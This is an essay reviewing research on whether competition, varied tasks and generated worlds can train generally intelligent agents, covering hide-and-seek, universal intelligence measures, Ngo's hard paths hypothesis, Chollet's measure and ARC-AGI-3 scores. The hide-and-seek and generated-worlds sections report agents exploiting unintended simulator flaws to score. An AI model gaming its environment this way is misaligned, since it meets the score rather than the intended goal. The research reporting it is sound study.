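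There is little evidence of a long series of this kind in artificial agents. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave agents artificial genes and rewarded each agent for its own payoff plus a share of its partner's, in proportion to the genes they had in common. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Agents learned to cooperate when

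*c*/*b* < *h*

where *c* is what helping costs, *b* is what the partner gains and *h* is the fraction of genes they share. If helping costs 1 and gives the partner 2, agents help those with whom they share more than half their genes. This matches a well-known rule from biology. Rosseau and colleagues expect an arms race of ever better strategies in richer worlds, but their experiments had no such worlds, and the agents considered only the immediate payoff.

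### Why an arms race can go in circles

Agents that constantly adapt to each other don't necessarily improve. Suppose agents play rock-paper-scissors, and each new agent trains only to beat the latest one. An agent that always plays rock loses to one that always plays paper, which loses to scissors, which loses to rock. Each new agent beats its predecessor, but the fourth is the same as the first. Forgetting can cause similar loops in more complex games, because an old strategy can return once agents no longer remember how to beat it.

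The usual remedy is to keep old opponents and train against many of them. Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022), in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, describe a method called policy-space response oracles. It finds the best way to mix the strategies collected so far, trains a new agent to beat that mixture, adds the new agent to the collection and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors it would work like this:

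1. The collection starts with rock, so the new agent learns paper.
2. The best mixture of rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the next agent learns scissors.
3. The best mixture of all three is to play each a third of the time. No agent can beat this on average, so the process stops.

Building a collection of strategies this way takes a lot of computation in large games because each new strategy needs its own training run. A later method, neural population learning, stores the collection in one network, so that what it learns for one strategy can help with the others. Another approach adds a term that stops strategies from circling to the payoffs, and then gradually reduces that term.

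Some forgetting is harmless. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by self-play, rediscovered several standard move sequences that human experts use, then dropped some in favour of new variations.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) explains why some games need a larger collection of opponents than others. It pictures a game as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing how many cycles exist at that skill level. In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The top is widest in the middle, so an agent of middling skill can beat some equals and lose to others without improving. It needs enough varied opponents to get past this stage. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the most cycling among players of middling strength.

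The narrow tip of the top is a problem if rivalry is supposed to produce open-ended growth. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that as players improve in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the useful strategies shrink to a small set that beat each other in a cycle. At that point, the agents stop giving each other new experiences. The remedies for cycling don't help, because they make agents hard to beat without making the game richer. In rock-paper-scissors, the method above stops after three strategies because there is nothing more to find.

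Adding players or kinds of opponent can help. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, played at about the level of champions after training against several pools of opponents, where it had to learn to handle the particular strategies of each pool. Variety also helps with cooperation. Gemp and colleagues report that an agent trained with diverse partners in a cooking game worked well with unfamiliar agents and with people, although it had never trained on human data.

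Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues hope for what they call compounding innovation, in which each discovery creates opportunities for the next. Besides competition, they think it requires conditions such as lasting relationships and groups that become units of selection, as groups of cells did when they became animals. They acknowledge that current multi-agent methods do not achieve compounding innovation. In biology, the members of such groups tend to become simpler over time, so selecting for a capable group could produce simple members that work well together instead of generally intelligent individuals.

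### Hide-and-seek

The best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers trained in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Hiders scored 1 at each step if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers got the opposite. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. No reward depended on using the objects, yet the agents went through six stages of strategy.

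| Strategy | Team | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building a shelter from boxes and locking them | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Moving a ramp to the shelter and jumping in | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far from the shelter | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding it to the shelter | Seekers | About 380 million |
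| Locking every box before building | Hiders | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the process to end when the hiders locked away the ramps. The box-riding strategy relied on an unintended feature of the simulation. Agents could push themselves along without touching the ground, so an agent holding the box beneath it could move itself and the box. Other agents found and used further flaws in the physics.

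In the standard set-up, the agents needed 132 million games, or about 32 billion time-steps, to reach the fourth stage. The researchers' computers completed these in 34 hours.

It also needed favourable conditions. With randomly placed walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had one member and the boxes never varied. Without walls, teams of varying size reached four stages and one-member teams reached only two. During training, a second network estimated each agent's future reward using information about the whole world, including what the agent couldn't see. When the researchers limited this network to what the agent could see, training never got past the third stage with the same amount of computation. Although the researchers didn't specify the strategies, they chose conditions in which the agents could find them.

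"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" compares hide-and-seek with rewarding a single agent for reaching situations it had rarely encountered. The reward worked well when the agent got credit only for new box positions. When new rotations, speeds and positions of other agents also counted, the agent moved the boxes much less. A designer using this method therefore has to specify which kinds of novelty matter, whereas competition in hide-and-seek gave agents a reason to use the boxes without the designer specifying it.

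To find out whether the agents had learned anything reusable, Baker and colleagues gave them further training on five new tasks with the same kinds of object. They compared the results with agents trained from scratch and agents first trained to seek novelty. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks:

- locking a box and returning to the starting point
- discovering the right order in which to lock four boxes
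- placing boxes on marked sites

On the fourth task, remembering how many boxes had gone behind each wall, they did slightly worse than the novelty-seekers. On the fifth, building a shelter round an object, they reached the same final score as agents trained from scratch but took slightly longer.

That last result is the most informative, because hiders had been building shelters for most of their training. Agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the building tasks as agents from later stages. Progress on memory was more lasting, with agents from the sixth stage scoring 20% higher than those from the first on locking a box and returning. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse separately. Competition had produced a series of new skills but helped only modestly with other tasks in the same simulated world.

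They also thought the game had probably reached its limit at six stages. Getting more stages would require a richer world, and supporting claims about generality would require a broader test than five tasks the researchers had picked themselves.

### Choosing a range of worlds

Legg and Hutter proposed a principled way to choose the range. In *Universal Intelligence* they turn their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

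Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. *K*(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. The formula halves an environment's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much.

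Legg and Hutter justify weighting simple worlds more heavily by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A longer formula also fits those numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. The weighting favours agents that, on average, choose the simpler explanation. A complex world can still be trivially easy, for example if every action earns full reward.

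*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to link intelligence to making good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) say that building a usable test from the definition is not straightforward, because no program can compute *K* exactly.

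The weighting causes a more serious problem for anyone selecting agents by how well they deal with other agents. If a skilled rival adds 1,000 bits to the description of a world, the measure gives that world about 10³⁰¹ times less weight than the same world without the rival, so skilled rivals hardly affect the score.

Tests have shown signs of this problem. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, report that people and fairly simple learning programs scored similarly on a prototype universal test. This may be because the test worlds rarely contained other agents capable of social behaviour.

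Adding opponents creates a circular problem, since the difficulty of the test then depends on how intelligent the opponents are, which is what the test is supposed to measure. José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues proposed the Darwin-Wallace distribution to avoid this. It works in generations:

1. Draw a world at random, favouring simple ones as Legg and Hutter do.
2. Fill it with agents drawn in the same way, so that most are very simple.
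3. Let them interact, and make agents that collect little reward more likely to die.
4. Replace the dead with agents drawn from the previous generation's distribution, and sometimes replace the world with a new one.
5. Use the resulting mix of agents as the population for the next generation, and repeat.

The probability of a test is the probability of its world multiplied by the probabilities of all the agents in it. A complicated agent may be extremely unlikely at first but become common if it keeps surviving. The other agents should therefore make the tests harder in later generations, and an agent's intelligence is how well it does among them across many worlds.

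Selecting agents over generations in changing worlds is closer to the conditions in which human minds evolved, and the changes make it harder for agents to succeed by mastering one game. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe the process as apparently intractable, so it is more useful as a goal than as a practical test. It also doesn't rule out cycles, since the survivors of one generation could be good only at beating that generation.

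### How varied tasks can produce a learner

Training an agent on a wide range of tasks can teach it to learn new tasks by itself, as well as giving it a wide range of skills. The agent's network needs some form of memory so that what happened earlier can still affect what it does next once training ends and its weights stop changing.

An agent faces a machine with two levers, only one of which pays out. It gets ten pulls, then moves on to another machine. If the left lever always pays, training will produce an agent that always pulls left and scores 10, and memory doesn't help. If the paying lever varies at random between machines, an agent that always pulls left averages 5. An agent with memory can try one lever and switch if it doesn't pay. It scores 10 when its first guess is right and 9 when it is wrong, for an average of 9.5.

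Selection for a high score over many machines therefore favours an agent that experiments and remembers the results. The training program is the outer loop, and the agent's behaviour during its ten pulls is the inner loop. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) argues more generally that an agent in an unfamiliar environment can benefit from its history even when it sees everything around it, because past events help to reveal how the environment works.

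The main reason to expect a wide range of tasks to matter is that an agent can't have a ready answer for each of a very large number of tasks, so more general ways of learning become worthwhile. If there are only two kinds of machine, the agent just has to work out which one it is facing.

DeepMind tried this on a large scale with XLand, a three-dimensional simulated space introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). A program generated both the worlds and the multiplayer games played in them, so agents faced varied tasks as well as rivals and partners. Researchers trained the agents in generations, and each generation started by learning from the best agent of the previous one. They measured progress across the whole spread of scores instead of by the average, so an agent couldn't make up for failing at many tasks by excelling at a few.

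The final agents learned without human demonstrations. They failed completely on only a small percentage of the tasks held back from training, all of which were also impossible for humans. These results cover a much wider range of tasks than hide-and-seek, but the test tasks came from the same space as the training tasks.

DeepMind followed this with AdA, an agent trained to improve over repeated attempts at the same task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares it with people on 30 hand-written tasks kept out of training. Both improved with more attempts, AdA on more than 80% of the tasks. On most tasks, AdA improved at least as fast as the people did, especially over the first few attempts.

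AdA is strong evidence that selection over many tasks can produce fast learning rather than just a large store of skills. It is weaker evidence of human-like generality, because AdA had practised in a huge number of related worlds, while the people it was compared with brought experience from a world that had little in common with the tests. The comparison measured only how fast each improved on these tasks, so it doesn't show how far either could generalize beyond them.

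Varied worlds can also produce bodies that make learning easier. *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021) evolved simulated bodies on flat ground, on uneven ground, or on uneven ground where they also had to move an object, then tested how well agents with these bodies learned new tasks. Bodies from the hardest setting did better than those from flat ground across seven test tasks. Bodies from uneven ground alone did better on five of six tasks involving agility and stability, but about the same on object-handling tasks. Added complexity helped most when the new tasks made demands similar to those of the world where the bodies evolved.

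### Letting algorithms build the worlds

People still had to decide what XLand's world generator could make. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes automating much more, using AI-generating algorithms that would start from something simple and learn how to produce general AI. Clune contrasts them with the "manual" path of designing each part by hand. He lists dozens of candidate parts and doubts that anyone knows how many more there are. Parts that work well separately may also interfere with each other, and few research groups have the size or patience to assemble so many.

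An AI-generating algorithm would have three parts, which Clune calls pillars. The first searches for the network's structure, the second searches for the method by which the network learns, and the third generates the worlds it learns in. Clune considers the third the hardest and least understood. He and his colleagues had taken a first step towards it with POET, the program that evolves obstacle courses together with walkers.

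Clune argues mainly from the history of computer vision. Programmers first tried to write vision systems by hand, then designed detectors for features such as edges and let learning algorithms combine them. From about 2012, systems that learned everything from images did better than both and were easier to apply to new tasks. Clune expects learned designs to overtake hand-designed learning systems in the same way, though he says he is very uncertain which path will succeed first.

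The precedent applies better to the first two pillars than to the third. Vision researchers could check whether a learned detector was better by testing it on labelled images. A program that generates worlds has no equivalent set of correct answers. It needs some measure of whether a world is worth learning from, and a world can be new and difficult without teaching an agent anything useful elsewhere.

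Clune also cites human evolution as proof that such an algorithm can work, though the observer selection effect and the enormous amount of computation involved limit what we can conclude from it.

### Training in generated worlds since 2025

Researchers now generate environments for agents built on language models, which start with a great deal of knowledge from human text. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and describes two ways to make an environment. One is to write it as code and explicit rules, often with automatic checks on whether the agent has succeeded. The other is to train a neural network to predict what the agent would see after each action, so that the network serves as the world. Coded environments give more reliable feedback, while learned ones can vary almost without limit.

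*Agent-World* (April 2026) describes a system that uses the first approach. It collects real databases and software tools on many themes and creates tasks whose answers a program can check. After each round of training, it tests the agents for weaknesses and creates more tasks to address them. The trained agents did better than strong alternatives across 23 benchmarks, and performance rose with the variety of environments, the number of rounds and the difficulty of the tasks. The link with variety supports the case for breadth, but the agents trained in environments where they use software tools, so it is little evidence about transfer to other kinds of problem.

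Google DeepMind tested the second approach with SIMA 2, an agent that acts in three-dimensional virtual worlds (*SIMA 2*, 2025). The experiment used realistic worlds generated by a model called Genie 3, with urban scenes for training and natural scenes for testing. Most tasks involved finding the way to something, such as a red mushroom. SIMA 2 practised in the urban scenes, a version of Google's Gemini model scored its attempts, and the researchers trained SIMA 2 on the results. It then did better than before on most of the tasks in natural scenes.

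The agent did transfer to unseen worlds, and nobody had to write a scoring rule for each task. But streets and forests differ more in how they look than in what navigating them requires. The agent also started from a pretrained language model, and another pretrained language model judged its success, so the experiment can't show how much selection could achieve without human knowledge.

Learned worlds also make it easy to test what an agent has understood. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) describes a system that edits new objects into a scene and writes matching instructions. Researchers can use it to check, for example, whether a robot's controller handles colours better than shapes. The paper also proposes a loop in which an agent practises in a learned world and then acts in the real one, and the results improve both the agent and the learned world.

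That process matters because agents exploit mistakes in their worlds. OpenAI's seekers found a flaw in a physics simulator written by people, and a learned world could have many more. Networks trained on taxi directions can imply a map with impossible streets, and an agent that practised on such a map could learn to rely on them. Real-world data would correct the errors an agent runs into, but not those in places it never visits.

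Li and colleagues find that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment is correct, but have done much less work on measuring how varied, complex or realistic it is. They also find existing environments poorly suited to several agents at once. Most generated worlds therefore lack the rivals that drove learning in hide-and-seek. A designer who wants both generated worlds and rivals has to keep the world, the other agents and the difficulty changing together.

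## Why useful behaviour can stop at narrow skill

A designer can keep the world, the rivals and the difficulty changing and still end up with a system that is good only in that world. In 2020 Richard Ngo described two hypotheses about how likely this is. The easy paths hypothesis says that training would readily lead to general intelligence in many environments. The hard paths hypothesis says that such environments are rare, and that even a large collection of tasks will usually produce narrow skills. If the easy paths hypothesis is right, almost any rich world will do, given enough computation. Under the hard paths hypothesis, the designer has to find the right features first, and extra computation in the wrong world will only improve the system's narrow skills.

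### Scoring best and being reachable

A general system might outscore every narrow one in some environment, but training might never find it. Ngo explains this with a landscape in which each point is one possible setting of a network's weights and height is the size of its error. Gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts. The general system may be at the bottom of the deepest valley, but training will miss it if the slopes near the starting point lead into a shallower one.

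Suppose a fixed route round the bushes brings the simulated animal 60 berries a week, while a planner with a map, a timer for each bush and a forecast of the rival's movements would bring 100. The planner's parts may not help until the animal has all of them. An animal with only a map might get 50 berries, because the map uses connections that the route needed, and one with a map and a timer might get 55. Selection will then improve the fixed route, perhaps to 65 berries, and eliminate every animal that starts to develop a map. But if a map alone brought 70 berries and a timer raised that to 85, the same selection would build the planner one part at a time, even though the complete planner would still bring 100 berries, as in the first case.

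Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Ngo's argument, pointed out that the hard paths hypothesis could be true even if a general system would score best in most environments. Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that intelligence helps to maximise reward. Their claim is about which system would score best, so it gives supporters little reason to think that small improvements lead to that system.

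The answer also depends on the training method. A perfect search would find the deepest valley whatever the landscape looked like. Ngo assumed methods similar to today's gradient descent, applied to networks with little built-in knowledge. Designers can reshape the landscape by rewarding intermediate steps, but only if they know what those steps are.

### Animals with enlarged brains

To test intuitions about the two hypotheses, Ngo imagines giving any animal species as many neurons as a human has. The brain magically keeps its old size and weight and needs no energy. The animal's body stays in its present form, and only the brain evolves. Ngo then asks how many species would reach general intelligence within about a hundred million years if humans never interfered.

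If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should reach it. Ngo expects nearly all would evolve some new skills useful in their own surroundings, but most would never do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Some are too solitary for communication to matter much. Others have bodies that can't handle complex tools, or would soon exploit other animals so successfully that more intelligence would help them little.

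He also lists features of our ancestors' lives that may have steered them towards general intelligence:

- large groups, coordinated hunting and the detection of people who broke the rules
- long childhoods, close ties with parents and the benefits of teaching
- sexual selection, including the possibility of infidelity
- the calories in meat, especially cooked meat
- dexterous fingers, a versatile voice and sharp senses

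Ngo called the list incomplete, and nobody knows which items were necessary. If ten independent features were all necessary and each had an even chance of appearing in a designer's world, only about one world in a thousand would have all ten. Designers can improve those odds by choosing features deliberately. For example, they can give a system language from the start, whereas our ancestors had to evolve it. But Ngo thought other features would be much harder to supply. Even the best video games of 2020 were far from letting a character handle objects as freely as a person can by hand.

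The thought experiment expresses an intuition, so people with different intuitions will get different answers from it. It is also subject to observer selection effects, as Ngo acknowledges. Chimpanzees might do well with enlarged brains only because they share so much of our history. Even distant animals might share some ancient feature that led to general intelligence, such as sexual selection. Another candidate he suggests is the small storage capacity of DNA, which could have pushed animals away from narrow solutions because there was no room to store them all.

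One reader objected that a lack of environments wasn't holding AI back. Nobody had failed at Go for want of a simulator, and in 2020 researchers still had unsolved games in their existing test suites. Ngo asked in reply whether researchers with 10,000 times as much computation and algorithms ten years ahead of their time would know what to train on to get much closer to general intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, later gave a different reason for optimism about environments: setting a problem usually takes less effort than solving it, so designers should be able to keep challenging smarter systems. But a problem can be hard without requiring general thinking. Chess, for example, is easy to set up and very hard to play well, yet a system can master it with narrow skill.

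### What GPT-3 changed

Both Ngo and Shah came to think easy paths more likely because of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It had learned only to predict text, yet it could attempt many tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for. Shah had considered the hard paths hypothesis a central reason to expect general intelligence later than many of his colleagues did. After GPT-3, he thought it more likely that designing the environment wouldn't be too hard, and he expected general intelligence sooner. Ngo agreed that the environment seemed to matter less than he had thought.

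Ngo argued that if GPT-3 could do so well without being able to reason, this was evidence that the task did not require reasoning. A chess program's success is the same type of evidence, but much stronger. Another commenter blamed the network's design instead, and expected a different design trained on the same text to become generally intelligent. By 2021, Ngo had come to see memorising patterns and general intelligence as two ends of a spectrum. In his view, a system that has to memorise more and more patterns from the real world does better if it understands them at a higher level, and so gradually builds a world model.

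GPT-3 is good evidence that at least one environment, human text, leads a long way towards general intelligence. It is weaker evidence that many environments do, because human text is unusual. People already had general intelligence when they wrote it, and they recorded what they had learned in many fields.

### The chess lesson

The history of chess programs is the main evidence that people misjudge which tasks need general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Good human players plan, weigh evidence and learn from their mistakes, so a machine that played well would presumably have to do the same.

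IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second and scoring them with rules that its builders had tuned with the help of strong players. It could only play chess, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) notes that even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall.

Deep Blue shows that playing chess well takes less general intelligence than people thought, but it doesn't show what selection would produce, because people designed it. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better test. In 2017 it learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi entirely by self-play, which is close to selecting purely for useful behaviour. DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game. The chess network was rewarded only for winning at chess, and a wider ability would not have helped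 it win.

Ngo added StarCraft, the team game Dota 2 and predicting protein shapes to the list of challenges that AI had met without becoming general. In 2021 he expected the pattern to continue until AI was better than people at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of office work and research. He argued that anyone who thinks a task will force general intelligence to appear should explain how that view differs from what earlier researchers believed about chess.

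Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that chess stopped counting as a sign of intelligence once machines could play it well. Critics had a reason for this change, since anybody could look at how Deep Blue worked and see that its method would not carry over to other problems. People often complain that critics stop counting any achievement as intelligent as soon as a machine manages it, and the complaint is fair when critics give no reason for the change.

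### Skill that data or designers supply

François Chollet, an AI researcher, based a definition of intelligence on this lesson in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes skill, how well a system does a task, from the ability to acquire skills. He argues that designers can reach almost any level of skill by giving a system enough training data or building in enough knowledge of the task. His examples include OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2 play. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, some players had found strategies that reliably beat it.

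Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system turns what it has into new skill. Leaving out some weightings, its score on one task is

*GD* / (*P* + *E*)

*GD* is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the full solution that goes beyond the simplest solution to the training examples. *P* is the share of the solution the system had from the start, and *E* is the amount of relevant information it gained from experience. Chollet averages this over a range of tasks, giving more weight to tasks that matter more.

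Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game where *GD* is 0.6, and *E* is 0.4 for both. One started with little relevant knowledge, so its *P* is 0.1 and it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 1.2. The other had most of the solution built in, so its *P* is 0.8 and it scores 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.5. Block's lookup table is the extreme case, because its programmers supplied everything in advance. Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's.

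Software from Unizen AI, a Swedish company, may be a recent example of skill supplied by a system's developers. In a November 2026 press release, the company reported that the software had scored 79.86 out of 100 on a set of 60 research tasks, running on an ordinary laptop for about $0.20, and had beaten every AI model in the benchmark's own paper. The best of those models scored 51.60 when given only the objective and the data. Unizen's software uses a separate mathematical model built for each task. The figures come from the company's own unofficial run, but if they are right, most of the skill belongs to whoever built the 60 models.

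Selecting for useful behaviour has the same weakness, because a task score rewards skill regardless of how the system acquired it. Ngo told AXRP that a system working in a narrow domain can memorise a set of rules of thumb, or store everything it needs in its weights. Memorising is no longer enough when the tasks vary widely, when the system has little data for each, or when it has to act coherently for weeks or months. A designer can build these conditions into the selection, as in the lever-pulling example and DeepMind's AdA. But the designer still has to choose the tasks, and selection may favour efficient learning of only those tasks.

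### When the score leads away from the goal

A score can also steer the search away from the ability it is supposed to measure. Lehman and Stanley's maze is a simple example. Robots selected for getting close to the exit ended up in dead ends, because a robot had to move away from the exit before it could reach it, and selection removed every robot that moved away.

Their alternative, novelty search, replaces the score with a measure of how unusual a robot's behaviour is:

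novelty = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*

In the maze, a robot's behaviour is the place where it finishes. The *d*s are the distances from there to the *k* nearest finishing places among robots in the current population and an archive of earlier robots. If the three nearest are 2, 3 and 4 metres away, the robot's novelty is 3. If it stops in a crowded dead end where the nearest are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres away, its novelty is 0.2. Once many robots have visited a dead end, selection favours those that go somewhere else. Simple behaviours run out first, so the search tends to move on to more complicated ones.

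Novelty search also produced better walking than direct selection for distance in a simulated two-legged robot. Falling over in a new way didn't raise the distance score, but it could lead to swinging a leg. But in the maze, novelty search lost its advantage when Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, because the robots could find endless new places to stop outside. Most new behaviour in a large world is useless, so novelty search works best where the walls, or the designer's choice of what counts as different, rule most of it out.

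Rewarding visible progress towards general intelligence may fail because the steps that led to human thought may not have looked intelligent at the time. An intelligence test would have given a worm and a relative with slightly better-connected neurons the same score of zero, so it could not have favoured the relative. But evolution did not score animals on intelligence, so this argument is stronger against selecting directly for intelligence than against selecting for useful behaviour in a world with many ways to survive.

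### Equal outputs from different networks

Stanley and his colleagues have since argued that the route a search takes affects the internal structure of the network it finds, even when the final behaviour is the same. Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors a set of pictures, each drawn by a small network that takes the position of a point and gives its brightness or colour. Visitors picked the pictures they liked, and the site bred mutated offspring from them. Most visitors had no target in mind. One picture of a car descended from a picture of an alien's face, whose eyes became the wheels.

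In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) took Picbreeder networks that draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and used gradient descent to train networks of the same structure to draw the same images. The trained networks produced nearly identical pictures. To see how each network did it, the researchers drew the pattern each internal unit contributed and observed how changing single weights affected the picture.

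The Picbreeder skull came from a network with orderly parts. Changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the trained network, similar changes mostly smeared or broke up the whole image. That network had no single place that represented the skull's symmetry, so the left and right sides could stop matching. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is "fractured" because the network stores one idea in several unconnected pieces, and "entangled" because it mixes together things that ought to be independent.

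Testing outputs would not distinguish such networks, because each has only one picture to draw and both draw it correctly. The difference shows only when the picture has to change. A network that represents symmetry once can adapt to a wider skull by changing a few weights, while a fractured one has to relearn each side. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have the same flaw, and that it could limit how well they generalise, create and keep learning.

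For large models this is still a hypothesis. The clearest evidence comes from tiny networks that each learned a single image, whereas a network that has to draw millions of images might have to reuse its parts. The comparison also doesn't show that pursuing an objective caused the disorder, because the Picbreeder networks also grew gradually, changed by mutation, and were selected by human visitors, who may have preferred pictures that varied in orderly ways. It does show that networks with equal scores can differ in ways that matter for transfer. A similar problem may explain why hide-and-seek agents' shelter-building skills hardly helped them build a different kind of shelter.

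### A test built to measure learning

Chollet's distinction led to a series of tests called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition built around these tests, two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first version. Each puzzle in the second version was solved by at least two members of the public without training. The organisers report the best AI scores only on puzzles they keep private, to reduce the chance that a system has seen them before.

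ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses games instead. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. The games assume only basic knowledge that all people share. Scoring gives more credit for harder levels and less for solutions found by brute force, so a system can't do well by trying everything. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games to find out how many actions people need.

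At first the results fitted the hard paths hypothesis well. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that every leading AI system scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models. These models could already write software and pass professional exams.

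Scores then rose fast. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes it translating the games into algebra and deriving equations for reflections, which researchers had not seen a model do in these games before. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions.

### How much the harness matters

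A model plays these games through a harness, the software that passes it each screen and returns its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored up to 99.9% with this harness.

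OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% because the harness discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

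The adapter lets Astra keep a memory of its own reasoning, as human players do, and that memory isn't knowledge of the game. Critics still see it as a form of help, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the view that Astra's best score relied on specialised software that rival developers can't use. The Decoder reports that Chollet ruled out harnesses with built-in knowledge of the benchmark, which is a sensible place to draw the line. One earlier harness, designed around a few of the public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, which makes the gain bought skill in Chollet's sense.

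Astra's scores also suggest that the Standard harness tests note-taking as much as learning. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% however much reasoning it used, but with only its own notes its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. ARC Prize still thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and uses those conditions to compare companies fairly.

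OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has since slightly exceeded Astra's best score, and models from Google and Anthropic have come close to it. The table's figures are from ARC Prize's *Results*, which goes up to 20 November 2026. The highest ARC-AGI-3 scores in it probably come from set-ups like the Provider Adapter, so they don't continue the series that ended at 62.7%.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
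|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 15 October | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |

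The lower rows are perhaps the best current illustration of narrow skill. Inkling 2 Small solves nearly all the puzzles in the first version and most in the second, yet almost none of that ability carries over to games that rely on the same basic knowledge. Some of the gap may come from the harness, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's changes to the settings only roughly tripled Sol's score, and a similar gain would raise Inkling's score from 2.55% to less than 8%.

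### What a perfect score leaves open

Astra also learned the games efficiently. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI. Astra's notes recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact code it invented as it played. In a separate test that let it run programs, it built a model of each game and searched for solutions. So a trained system can form a world model of something unfamiliar and plan with it, which the chess lesson gave little reason to expect.

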